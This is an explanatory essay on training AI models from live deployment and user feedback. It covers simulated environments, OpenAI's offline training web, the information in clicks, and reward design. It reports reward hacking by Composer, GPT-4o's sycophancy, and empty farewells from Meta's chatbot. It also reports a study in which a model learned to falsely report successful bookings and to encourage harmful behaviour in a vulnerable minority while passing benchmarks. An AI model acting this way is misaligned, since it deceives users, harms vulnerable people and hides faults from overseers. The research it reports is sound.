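It could happen without any deliberate plan, because everything a model reads can affect which action it chooses. Suppose every training container has an empty home folder and a clock set to the same date. Training could then make a trick more likely when those details are present and leave the model's behaviour on a customer's laptop almost unchanged. The model's scores would rise without any improvement for its users.

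Live training avoids this mismatch because the model learns in the situations where people use it. It doesn't prevent reward hacking, since Composer also learned to game its reward while training with real users.

Cursor has also tried to make its simulations more realistic. Cassano says ordinary containers do not reproduce a programmer's computer well enough, so Cursor built its own system of virtual machines, which imitate whole computers. Training may require 100,000 of them at once. Dzhulgakov advises companies to train on an isolated copy of their own product, including its database. An agent would then practise on the real software, though not with real users.

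In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown gives similar advice. Brown is a researcher at Prime Intellect, which runs an exchange for training environments. He says a product can often serve as the environment if its users work directly with an agent, but a company that wants a model to be good at a programming language across many applications would need a range of separate environments.

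In either case, the builders must decide which parts to simulate fully and which to "mock", or replace with a stand-in that gives prepared answers. For the shopping agent, a payment system that always replies "accepted" might be good enough for learning to choose a coat, but it would teach the agent nothing about handling a declined card.

### The big world and the market for small ones

Sutton and Javed think that better engineering will never remove the need to learn from the real world. Their reason, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. No agent can store a complete and accurate picture of the world, so it has to use approximations, which work best when they suit the part of the world the agent is in. The agent must therefore keep learning as it moves or its surroundings change.

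A simulator is a program that people wrote, so it is tiny compared with the world. Sutton calls any simulation "microscopic". Javed adds that simulations depend on experts. To train a drone in simulation to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, engineers would first have to work out what data to generate. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need them to do this.

Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some newer self-driving car companies trained mainly in simulation and then adapted their systems to real roads. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build those simulations, find where they differed from real driving, and correct them. He wants the agent to do this work itself, by learning its own model of the world and fixing the model when a prediction fails. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen when the car drives on real roads.

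The premise is clearly true, but it is not enough to support Sutton and Javed's conclusion. An AI can learn a skill in a simulator that includes only what matters for that skill. Figure's simulator, for example, did not need to include the weather or the stock market. The self-driving example also shows that people can repair a simulator when it fails. Javed's reply is about the cost of those repairs, which may fall as AI writes more of the code.

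The claim that agents must keep learning also leaves open how they should do it. An agent could adapt to its part of the world in context, as Amodei expects, without changing its weights. The argument does not favour one shared model for everyone, either. If approximations should suit each agent's surroundings, updating weights separately for each user may work better than a shared update based on millions of users.

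A large market has grown around the bet that enough small simulated environments will suffice for training AI. Kourabi and his co-author counted more than 35 companies that sold training environments in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. They believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen, and that OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall. In its summary of the Prime Intellect interview, Sequoia Capital calls building environments "the new data labeling", referring to the work people once did marking up examples for AI to imitate.

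Programming gets the most investment, partly because past code changes supply ready-made tasks. SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each task, and software then confirmed that at least one test failed before the human fix and passed after it. The process kept only 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes, but it was fully automatic. SWE-smith makes more tasks by putting new bugs into working code. There is no comparable archive of sales calls that a model could retry with the customer in the same initial mood.

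Some roboticists are also betting on simulation, even though their field has the best-known sim-to-real gap. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot learning to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then RL in simulators built from real-world data. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many reusable simulated ones, so a team can vary the conditions and find failures before risking a physical robot.

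If this works, developers would still need live use, but mainly as material for simulators. For example, a shop could use one coat return to simulate a thousand purchases with equally confusing size charts. Models may eventually build their own practice environments.

### Will skills carry over?

Developers can't simulate every job, so the bet on simulated environments also depends on whether skills learned in them transfer to work that nobody simulated. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate how likely this is. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that agents will often have to learn about unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations. This would limit the speed of progress, because developers would have to wait for the data and few people would willingly bear the consequences of the agents' mistakes.

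Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, replied that training on games, code and other simulated tasks might make models so good at learning that they would need little practice on real tasks. Narayanan agreed that this would count strongly against his view, as would a truly convincing simulation. They agree on what would settle the question but disagree about how likely models are to become such good learners.

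Narayanan also distinguishes the difficulty of getting data from the harm errors cause. He found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase. Better transfer would not remove this difference, because an agent might be excellent at choosing coats on average and still make too many expensive mistakes for customers to trust it with a credit card.

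By September 2026, researchers at smaller AI companies saw some transfer but were unsure how far it would go. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked three of them which technical obstacle would be most to blame if superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a persistent sim-to-real gap keeps it from doing as well at everything else. He thought this unlikely because RL already produces some generalisation in practice. This outcome would also require continual learning to remain unsolved.

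John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Millidge's scenario. He added that each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after a month or so of use, as its weaker judgment and poor ability to check its own work become the bottleneck. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten was more concerned with how far today's combination of network design and RL falls short of the best learner that could run on a chip.

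Patel had asked them to explain a disappointing outcome, so they were not predicting that one would happen. Still, Schulman's description of the first month fits Lee's account of the gap. A developer can test a new model on thousands of prepared tasks, but users will soon give it work unlike any of them.

### OpenAI's offline web

Developers also have a security reason to keep agents in simulation during training. After a series of security incidents, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had barred internet access during the training of its frontier models. It had resumed RL on these models on 1 October after a pause, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

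OpenAI's frontier models now practise on what the company calls an offline world. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, reports that all of the company's frontier RL uses web pages that it has saved and indexed in advance, on which agents learn to search, browse and use web applications. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to keep agents off the live internet during training until it considers its safeguards strong enough.

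Saved pages also make web tasks replayable, since many agents can start from the same page without affecting the live site. But products on a saved page can't sell out or change price unless someone has programmed them to. OpenAI has therefore accepted less realism in exchange for safety, at least while training its models.

This policy rules out one form of live training, in which an unfinished frontier model acts on the open internet and OpenAI updates its weights from the results. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* separates these research settings from customers' use of released models, and notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI could still learn from deployment by recording what happens when customers use a released model and training the next version on those records offline.

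A short cycle like Composer's would be harder to fit into this arrangement. OpenAI would have to treat each updated checkpoint as a finished model and complete the necessary safety work within hours, before the model could act on the internet again.

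## How much interaction data there is and how much it teaches

Records of how customers use released models could be a very large source of experience for training. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and more than two million business customers, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). But even if users produce more text than any pretraining corpus contains, that text might teach a model little about how to improve.

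### More text than a pretraining corpus

In October 2026, Google's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API, which lets other companies' software use the models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was 40% more than three months before. The figure was seven billion in October 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

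At 32 billion tokens a minute, Google's API handles about 46 trillion a day. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which the API handles in about eight hours. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on about 34 trillion, which takes the API about eighteen hours. Patel (2026) estimates in *The sample efficiency black hole* that the strongest models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The API would handle even 300 trillion in less than a week.

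These totals greatly overstate how much new text there is, because an agent reads the same text many times. Suppose an agent takes 249 turns over a task, which was the median in Microsoft AI's training, and each turn adds 500 tokens. The finished session contains about 125,000 tokens. But the model reads the whole session so far at every turn, so a provider that counts every reading would record

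500 × (1 + 2 + … + 249) ≈ 15.6 million tokens

or 125 times as many.

People also type only a small part of what models process. Apple's Siri receives 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Rijo's *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (2026). If the average request is ten words long, that makes 25 billion words a day, about as much text as Google's API handles in one minute. Most of the API's traffic must be documents, code, tool output, and model-written text.

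A large share of interaction data can be the model's own output. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the completion model in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding tool, wrote about 40% of its users' code. A model learns little from its own output alone. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's attempts at a task contain no useful signal for improving at it until something scores them.

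Contracts reduce the supply further. Providers usually promise business customers not to train on their data without permission, and much API traffic comes from such customers. Google's total does not show how much of the traffic it may use. If it may use 1%, it would get about 168 trillion tokens a year, five times the MAI-Thinking-1 corpus. But if its models had processed each of those tokens 100 times on average, the new text would be only 1.7 trillion tokens, a twentieth of that corpus. The usable supply could be much larger or much smaller than what developers already have.

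### How much a click can teach

Volume matters less if the model learns from users' reactions rather than from the text. A user who accepts or rejects a suggestion gives the model at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely, the average reply is less surprising and carries less information. For an outcome with probability p, the maximum is

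H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1, and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01.

Take a service the size of Cursor Tab, with 400 million requests a day. Assume that every request produces an acceptance or a rejection, that users accept 30% of suggestions, and that no signal repeats what another has already revealed. H(0.3) is about 0.88, so the service would collect at most

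400 million × 0.88 ≈ 350 million bits a day

This would fit in a 44-megabyte file. The true figure for Tab must be lower, because Tab often shows no suggestion.

For pretraining, assume that each token carries 2 bits. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a typical loss of about 1 bit per token, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates about 3 bits for most of training. Fifteen trillion tokens would then carry

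15 trillion × 2 = 30 trillion bits

At 350 million bits a day, users would need about 230 years of clicking to supply as much.

However, the figure of 30 trillion bits counts all the information in the text, and no model the size of Llama 3 could retain that much. Thinking Machines Lab cites experiments in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 could hold 140 billion bits, and the clicks would reach that total in about 13 months. The model would not absorb every click either, so 13 months of clicks are not equivalent to pretraining. But the size of the gap between clicks and pretraining depends on whether one counts the information a model receives or what it keeps.

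Counting clicks also ignores the richer feedback that users and software give. A rejection rules out one suggestion. An error message that names an undefined variable on line 40 also identifies the mistake, and a corrected line of code supplies the answer. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise one number between 1 and N. A model that is shown the number can learn it at once, but one that is told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of attempts proportional to N. The runs matched this prediction.

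The calculation can also overestimate how much the data teaches, because it counts repeated signals as if each were new. If a thousand programmers reject the same kind of suggestion, the model can predict the rest after the first few dozen rejections. The information that n yes-or-no signals give about a single unknown rate grows only as roughly ½ log₂ n, which is about 5 bits after a thousand signals and 10 bits after a million.

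### What 50,000 corrections did

Dong and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from corrections. When CodeBuddy suggested code, their software recorded the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moved to another file or changed the surrounding code, the software treated whatever code was now between those two parts as the right answer. A second language model cut this code down to the length of a useful suggestion, and an automatic check removed unsuitable examples. They trained the completion model to reproduce the remaining answers, including some cases where the right answer was to suggest nothing.

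The main training set had 50,000 examples. Over five months, as the team improved how it selected and prepared them, users' acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

If each example carried 40 bits, for instance 20 tokens at 2 bits each, the whole set would contain two million bits. This small amount of well-chosen information evidently had a large effect. CodeBuddy's 10,000 daily users make about 2.7 million requests a day, so their accept and reject signals could carry slightly more information in a single day than the whole set.

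Some of the improvement may have come from the second language model, which decided where each answer should end. The share of users' code that the model wrote rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that part of the higher acceptance rate came from making fewer bad suggestions, as with Cursor Tab.

### Few bits, large effects

In late 2025, Patel used the same kind of calculation to argue that RL extracts very little information from each attempt. If a model has a probability p of giving the right answer, showing it that answer provides −log₂ p bits. At a success rate of one in 100,000, that is 17 bits, while telling the model only whether its own answer was right provides 0.0002 bits on average. RL provides a comparable amount of information only when the model already succeeds fairly often.

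A deployed agent should usually meet that condition, since people stop using an agent that nearly always fails. But its outcomes become less informative as it improves. At a 95% success rate, each outcome carries at most 0.29 bits on average, and the failures supply about three-quarters of that.

Thinking Machines Lab gives a more formal version of the limit. In a policy-gradient method like Tab's, the update from one attempt is

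advantage × ∇ log π(attempt)

We can calculate the second factor from what the model did, without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. The advantage is a single number, and if it has B possible values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, however long the attempt or large the model.

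This suggests that RL should need only a small change to the weights. Thinking Machines Lab tested the idea with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common type of adapter. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so the model uses

W + BA

up to a constant factor. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the developer trains 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

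In one experiment, the lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. Training a rank-1 adapter, which has about three million weights for this model, worked as well as training all eight billion of the model's weights.

Morris and colleagues went much further, training a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on school-level word problems while changing only 13 numbers, which together occupy 26 bytes. Fixed matrices, partly calculated from the model's own weights, spread the effect of these numbers through the network. RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and fine-tuning 84%.

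Their explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model copy everything in an example, including its wording, because nothing marks which parts led to the right answer. In RL, the features that matter correlate with high rewards over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant ones cancel out.

Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar argument about pretraining. Pretraining supplies a huge number of bits, but most of them help the model predict words that don't affect whether it completes a task. RL supplies very few bits, all of them about whether the model succeeded. This would explain why RL can transform a model's performance in a few hundred steps, and why the improvement is often confined to the tasks that developers reward.

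Millidge accepts that RL still provides little information. It can precisely adjust a model that already behaves almost as desired, but it could not teach a model language from scratch. The 13-number experiment fits this account, since 26 bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic from scratch and must have brought out ability it already had. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and found that Llama models needed larger updates.

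Small updates have some advantages for deployment learning. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one server can hold many adapters and run them together on the same frozen model. A company could then give each customer separate weights, keep most of the efficiency of a shared model, and avoid much of the cost that Patel calculated for private copies. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel also suggests that learning little from each attempt may be an advantage, because the update leaves the model's other knowledge mostly unchanged.

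Yes-or-no outcomes are a poor way to teach facts, because each carries at most 1 bit. Suppose a company's handbook has 50,000 tokens and carries 1 bit per token. An agent that learned its contents only from accepted and rejected work would need at least 50,000 outcomes, while another agent could read the handbook. Thinking Machines Lab notes that this limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An agent that also learned to predict what it would observe next could learn far more from each episode.

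### How many interactions it takes to see a 2% improvement

The calculations so far give upper limits, and chance makes the real situation worse. Suppose users accept 30% of the current model's suggestions, and a new version would raise this by 2%, to 30.6%. A developer shows each version to a different group of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the developer needs about

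n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

interactions with each version. The two constants come from the chosen risks, p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.306:

n = 7.84 × 0.422 ÷ 0.006² ≈ 92,000

The test therefore needs about 184,000 interactions in total. How long that takes depends on the size of the service.

| Source of signals | Signals per day | Time to collect 184,000 |
|---|---|---|
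| Cursor Tab | 400 million | 40 seconds |
| CodeBuddy at Tencent Cloud | 2.7 million | 1.6 hours |
| One average CodeBuddy user | 273 | 22 months |
| One agent that finishes ten tasks a day | 10 | 50 years |

These times assume that every signal is independent, but one person's choices resemble each other. If each user contributes 273 signals with a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the test needs

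1 + 272 × 0.01 ≈ 3.7

times as many. On the other hand, it would need only about 8,400 interactions per version if "2%" meant two percentage points, from 30% to 32%. Cursor's announcement doesn't specify which kind of change it means by the 2.28% rise in lasting edits.

The number of interactions required also grows with the inverse square of the improvement, so detecting a relative gain of 0.2% instead of 2% would take about 100 times as many, or nine million per version. A model updated every few hours probably improves by much less than 2% each time, so a developer may have to measure the combined effect of many updates before it can tell whether they helped.

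Training has a similar problem with noise, because the developer must also find which changes to the weights would help. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving the error takes four times as many attempts. Jackson and colleagues collect so much data for each Composer update because of this noise.

At these rates, a single user's accept and reject signals can do little to improve a private model. People learn from far less data than models do. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Google's API now processes that many in less than half a second. An agent that learned as efficiently as a person might need only a few corrections from its user, and the table would not apply to it.

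### Does the millionth copy meet anything new?

If current methods need many users, a provider with more users should have an advantage, but it is unclear how much each additional user adds. In December 2025, Patel predicted diminishing returns. He expected the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next thousand to learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything important the other 999,999 had missed, and guessed that improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies.

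Dong and colleagues expect the rare cases to matter more. They argue that most of what experts know about solving problems stays in private projects and never reaches the internet. A widely used agent would keep meeting unusual requirements, get better at handling them, and attract more users who bring new ones. They suggest that data from these interactions could eventually contribute more to a model's ability than pretraining.

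Both views are compatible with a power law relating the number of copies to the number of distinct lessons they find, and the disagreement is largely about the exponent. If the number of lessons grew with the square root of the number of copies, a thousand copies would find about 32 lessons and a million would find 1,000. The last 999,000 copies would find 97% of the lessons, even though each would add only about a thousandth of a lesson on average. If the number grew with the tenth root instead, the million copies would find only twice as many lessons as the first thousand.

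There is little evidence on the value of interaction data. Dong and colleagues trained models on between 30,000 and 200,000 Python examples and found that, apart from a few outliers, the output matched a reference more closely as the number of examples grew. They take the lack of a plateau as a sign that more data will keep helping. But performance can keep rising while each additional example helps less, and a range of less than sevenfold is too narrow to predict the effect of data from a million deployed copies of a model.

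Another of their results fits Patel's view better. Programmers outside Tencent Cloud accepted 25.0% of suggestions from the earlier model and 37.6% from the one trained on Tencent programmers' code. This gain was at least as large as the one inside the company, so much of what the model had learned was probably common to programmers everywhere. A provider that added more users would soon exhaust such common lessons.

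OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. TechWeb reports that six months after signing up, they send about 50% more messages a day and use it for nearly twice as many kinds of work. This makes the supply of new situations less likely to run out soon, although a task that is new to one user may be familiar to the model.

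The value of interaction data also depends on who can use it. The millionth copy of a model will almost certainly encounter facts that no other copy has seen, such as which manager at a particular firm must approve a refund. Those facts help that firm but almost no one else, so they give little reason to update a shared model. Data about a rare software fault that could occur anywhere is more useful to the provider. But if only one copy in a million encounters the fault, the provider gets a single example, and a method that needs thousands of similar outcomes will learn almost nothing from it.

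## Finding a reward in live use

Even a provider with a billion users has to decide which of their reactions show that the model did well. When a model trains in a container, hidden tests check its work. A customer who asks an agent to plan a holiday provides no such tests and often says nothing about the result. Developers have to build a reward from whatever else they can observe, and RL then trains the model to score well on that measure, even where it differs from what the customer needs.

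### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | Delay | Noise | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up | Seconds or minutes | Few users rate anything, and they do so at particular moments | Flatter the user, or agree with them |
| Behaviour, such as accepting, editing or leaving | Seconds to hours | The same act can mean satisfaction or defeat | Avoid risky work, or prolong the conversation |
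| What the user writes next | Usually minutes | Someone has to interpret it, and it may reflect one person's taste | Hide mistakes so that nobody corrects them |
| Late outcomes, such as a sale, a merged code change or a recovery | Days to years | Many other causes affect the result | Pick easy cases, or push costs past the date of measurement |

Behaviour is the most plentiful of these signals, but it is often ambiguous. Search engines learn from clicks, but most chatbots get few. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tests mouse movements and eye tracking as signals, and finds that both vary greatly between people and depend strongly on the length of the response. A carelessly designed reward based on them could teach a model only to change the length of its answers.

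Edits reveal more, because they show what the user wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to use them. A developer can train the model to reproduce the edited text, or use RL with a reward that falls the more the user changes. But a user in a hurry may leave a bad draft unedited, and later users may want different things than the users who made the edits.

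Late outcomes come closest to what users care about. The agents in the banking tests by Tablan and colleagues learned from this kind of feedback, but the feedback was always accurate. Their gains may be smaller in real use, where customers forget to confirm that a problem is fixed and reviewers make mistakes.

Many quick ratings are not grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's sense, because they don't measure a consequence. A user who gives a recipe a thumbs-up before baking the cake is judging it in advance, as a hired rater would.

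### A reward with two levels

An agent that maximised just one grounded signal would be a poor general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward function, itself a neural network, that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal. The agent learns to maximise this reward. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the developer's software adjusts the reward function to raise that satisfaction, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

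In their example, a user asks an assistant to "improve my fitness", and the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps. A simple version with invented numbers might be

reward = a × extra steps (thousands a day) + b × extra sleep (half-hours) + c × fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute)

with a, b and c all starting at 1. Suppose a punishing plan adds 7,000 steps, costs the user an hour of sleep and leaves their heart rate unchanged. It scores 7 − 2 + 0 = 5. A moderate plan adds 2,000 steps and half an hour of sleep and lowers the heart rate by one beat, so it scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The assistant recommends the punishing plan, and the user reports that they are exhausted. The upper level responds by lowering a to 0.4. The punishing plan now scores 0.8 and the moderate one 2.8, so the assistant switches.

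This correction worked because the user soon felt the harm and blamed the plan. If the plan were slowly damaging the user's knee, all three measurements could keep improving until the user had to stop exercising. The upper level would have no complaint to act on before then.

Satisfaction can also be a misleading signal for the upper level. An assistant that sets easy targets and praises the user warmly may get better reports in the first month than one that asks for real effort. Silver and Sutton's reward function would take in the user's conversations as well as the measurements, so it could learn to reward praise. The upper level would also have little data from each user. One report a week gives about 50 a year, which might be enough to adjust three weights but not a neural network, so the developer would have to pool reports from many users with different bodies and goals.

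In a footnote, Silver and Sutton accept that human feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective in this design. They also say that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. How well the two levels work therefore depends on what happens when developers optimise a model for its users' approval, which several have tried.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates with several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

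The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence against thumbs-up data than people often assume. It is stronger evidence of a gap in testing, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its prepared tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

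By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the old version of the model the next day. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

A small bias in ratings can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the condition for light training: if answers that endorse a user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't, training makes endorsement more common. Suppose that a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and that its reward is the chance of a thumbs-up, which is 12% when it agrees and 10% when it corrects them. Under the RLHF objective with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by

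exp(reward gap ÷ β) = exp(0.02 ÷ β)

Agreement rises to 34% with β at 0.1, and to 54% with β at 0.02, which lets the model move further from its starting point. The proposed remedy is a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop the increase. Here, subtracting 0.02 from the reward for every agreeing answer would stop it, provided the developer could tell which users were mistaken.

### Training on hearts

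Meta published a cleaner experiment the same year. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji, which users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to about one reply in a thousand. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week, but this doesn't show that the hearts, or the replies that received them, made people stay.

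The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether each would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
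|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

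However, the farewells explain little of the gain. If the extra farewells also earned hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for less than a tenth of the 28%. Han and colleagues think a more cheerful tone caused most of the gain. Some users may well have preferred that tone, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

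Meta has since become more cautious about such signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried to predict signals such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes, and concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward for RL. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rewarded the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. It also gave too much weight to how happy the user had been before the latest reply.

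Meta now relies mainly on trained annotators who compare replies, and uses predicted user signals only to help choose examples for fine-tuning. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public increased use of the product in week-long A/B tests. The exception, version 12, shows that a reward based on annotators' judgments can also be unreliable. Version 12 had a 70.7% win rate against its predecessor according to one reward model, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats win rates above 65% as a warning sign.

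A reward model also goes out of date. One that Meta trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of similar comparisons from that batch, but on only 56 to 58% of those from the next three months. Guessing would score 50%. All this training was also meant to increase engagement, which may benefit Meta but not a lonely user who talks to a character all evening.

### Manipulating a minority

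In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen when users reward harmful behaviour. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they updated the model on the ratings and used the new version for the next round.

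In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. The chatbot learned to support them within a few rounds.

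The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such support. The model learned to encourage these vulnerable users and treated the rest properly. A model can learn this without scheming. If the text reveals which kind of user is present, it can earn a high score from both kinds, and its good behaviour with the 98% doesn't correct its behaviour with the others. The trained model also scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which makes the fault hard to find.

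The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the data, the booking agent stopped lying about its bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

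All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into their instructions. The experiment shows that RL can find a vulnerable minority, but not how large that minority is among real people or how often its members would reward real harm. Later evidence from real products confirms only the milder part of the result. ChatGPT became sycophantic and Meta's chatbot learned empty farewells, but neither company reported looking for behaviour aimed at a few susceptible users.

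### Corrections in chat logs

A written correction carries more information than a thumbs-up, and users write many corrections. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained some feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare and sometimes harmful as a reward. In one of their two collections, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and the users were praising it for doing so.

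To test whether complaints could improve a model, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write new answers to 20,000 requests that had led to complaints. In one condition it was given the request and the complaint, and in the other only the request. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on the answers. When the answers were written using complaints from one collection, one of the models, Vicuna, improved from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10 on short questions but fell from 28.0 to 23.4 on longer, harder ones. This may be because the harder questions were already clear, and the training had taught the model to guess at what users had left unsaid.

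Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but the scoring is faulty. They asked models to revise 1,000 real answers that users had complained about. A large model fixed 89% of the problems when it was shown the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. A small model fixed 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. But when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Liu and colleagues also used an AI judge, so their tests may have missed real improvements.

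This reply weakens the 2025 result without overturning it, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model on them. Their count of fixed problems also came from an AI judge, which agreed only weakly with people on the real conversations. Before revising the answers, they had removed more than half of the complaints, because an AI filter classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is describing their own diet. That feedback would be useful for weights or notes kept separately for that user, but using it as a reward for a shared model could lead the model to give everyone vegan recipes.

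### Consequences that arrive weeks later

Ratings and corrections miss any harm that appears after the conversation ends. An agent that runs a business might make 20 decisions a day, or about 1,800 before anyone knows the quarter's profit. Working out which decisions raised or lowered that profit is the credit assignment problem.

One approach is to use a value function, like the one that scored the laundry robots' movements. Suppose it predicts that a restaurant will spend $50,000 with a wholesaler this year, then lowers the prediction to $46,000 after a late delivery. The agent can receive a $4,000 penalty that day instead of waiting for the restaurant to leave. But the value function needs many completed examples to learn the effects of late deliveries. These accumulate slowly for a wholesaler, which gets one result per customer per year, whereas a robot finishes folding a shirt in minutes.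 Silver and Sutton list estimating value functions from long, unfinished streams among the methods researchers still need to develop.

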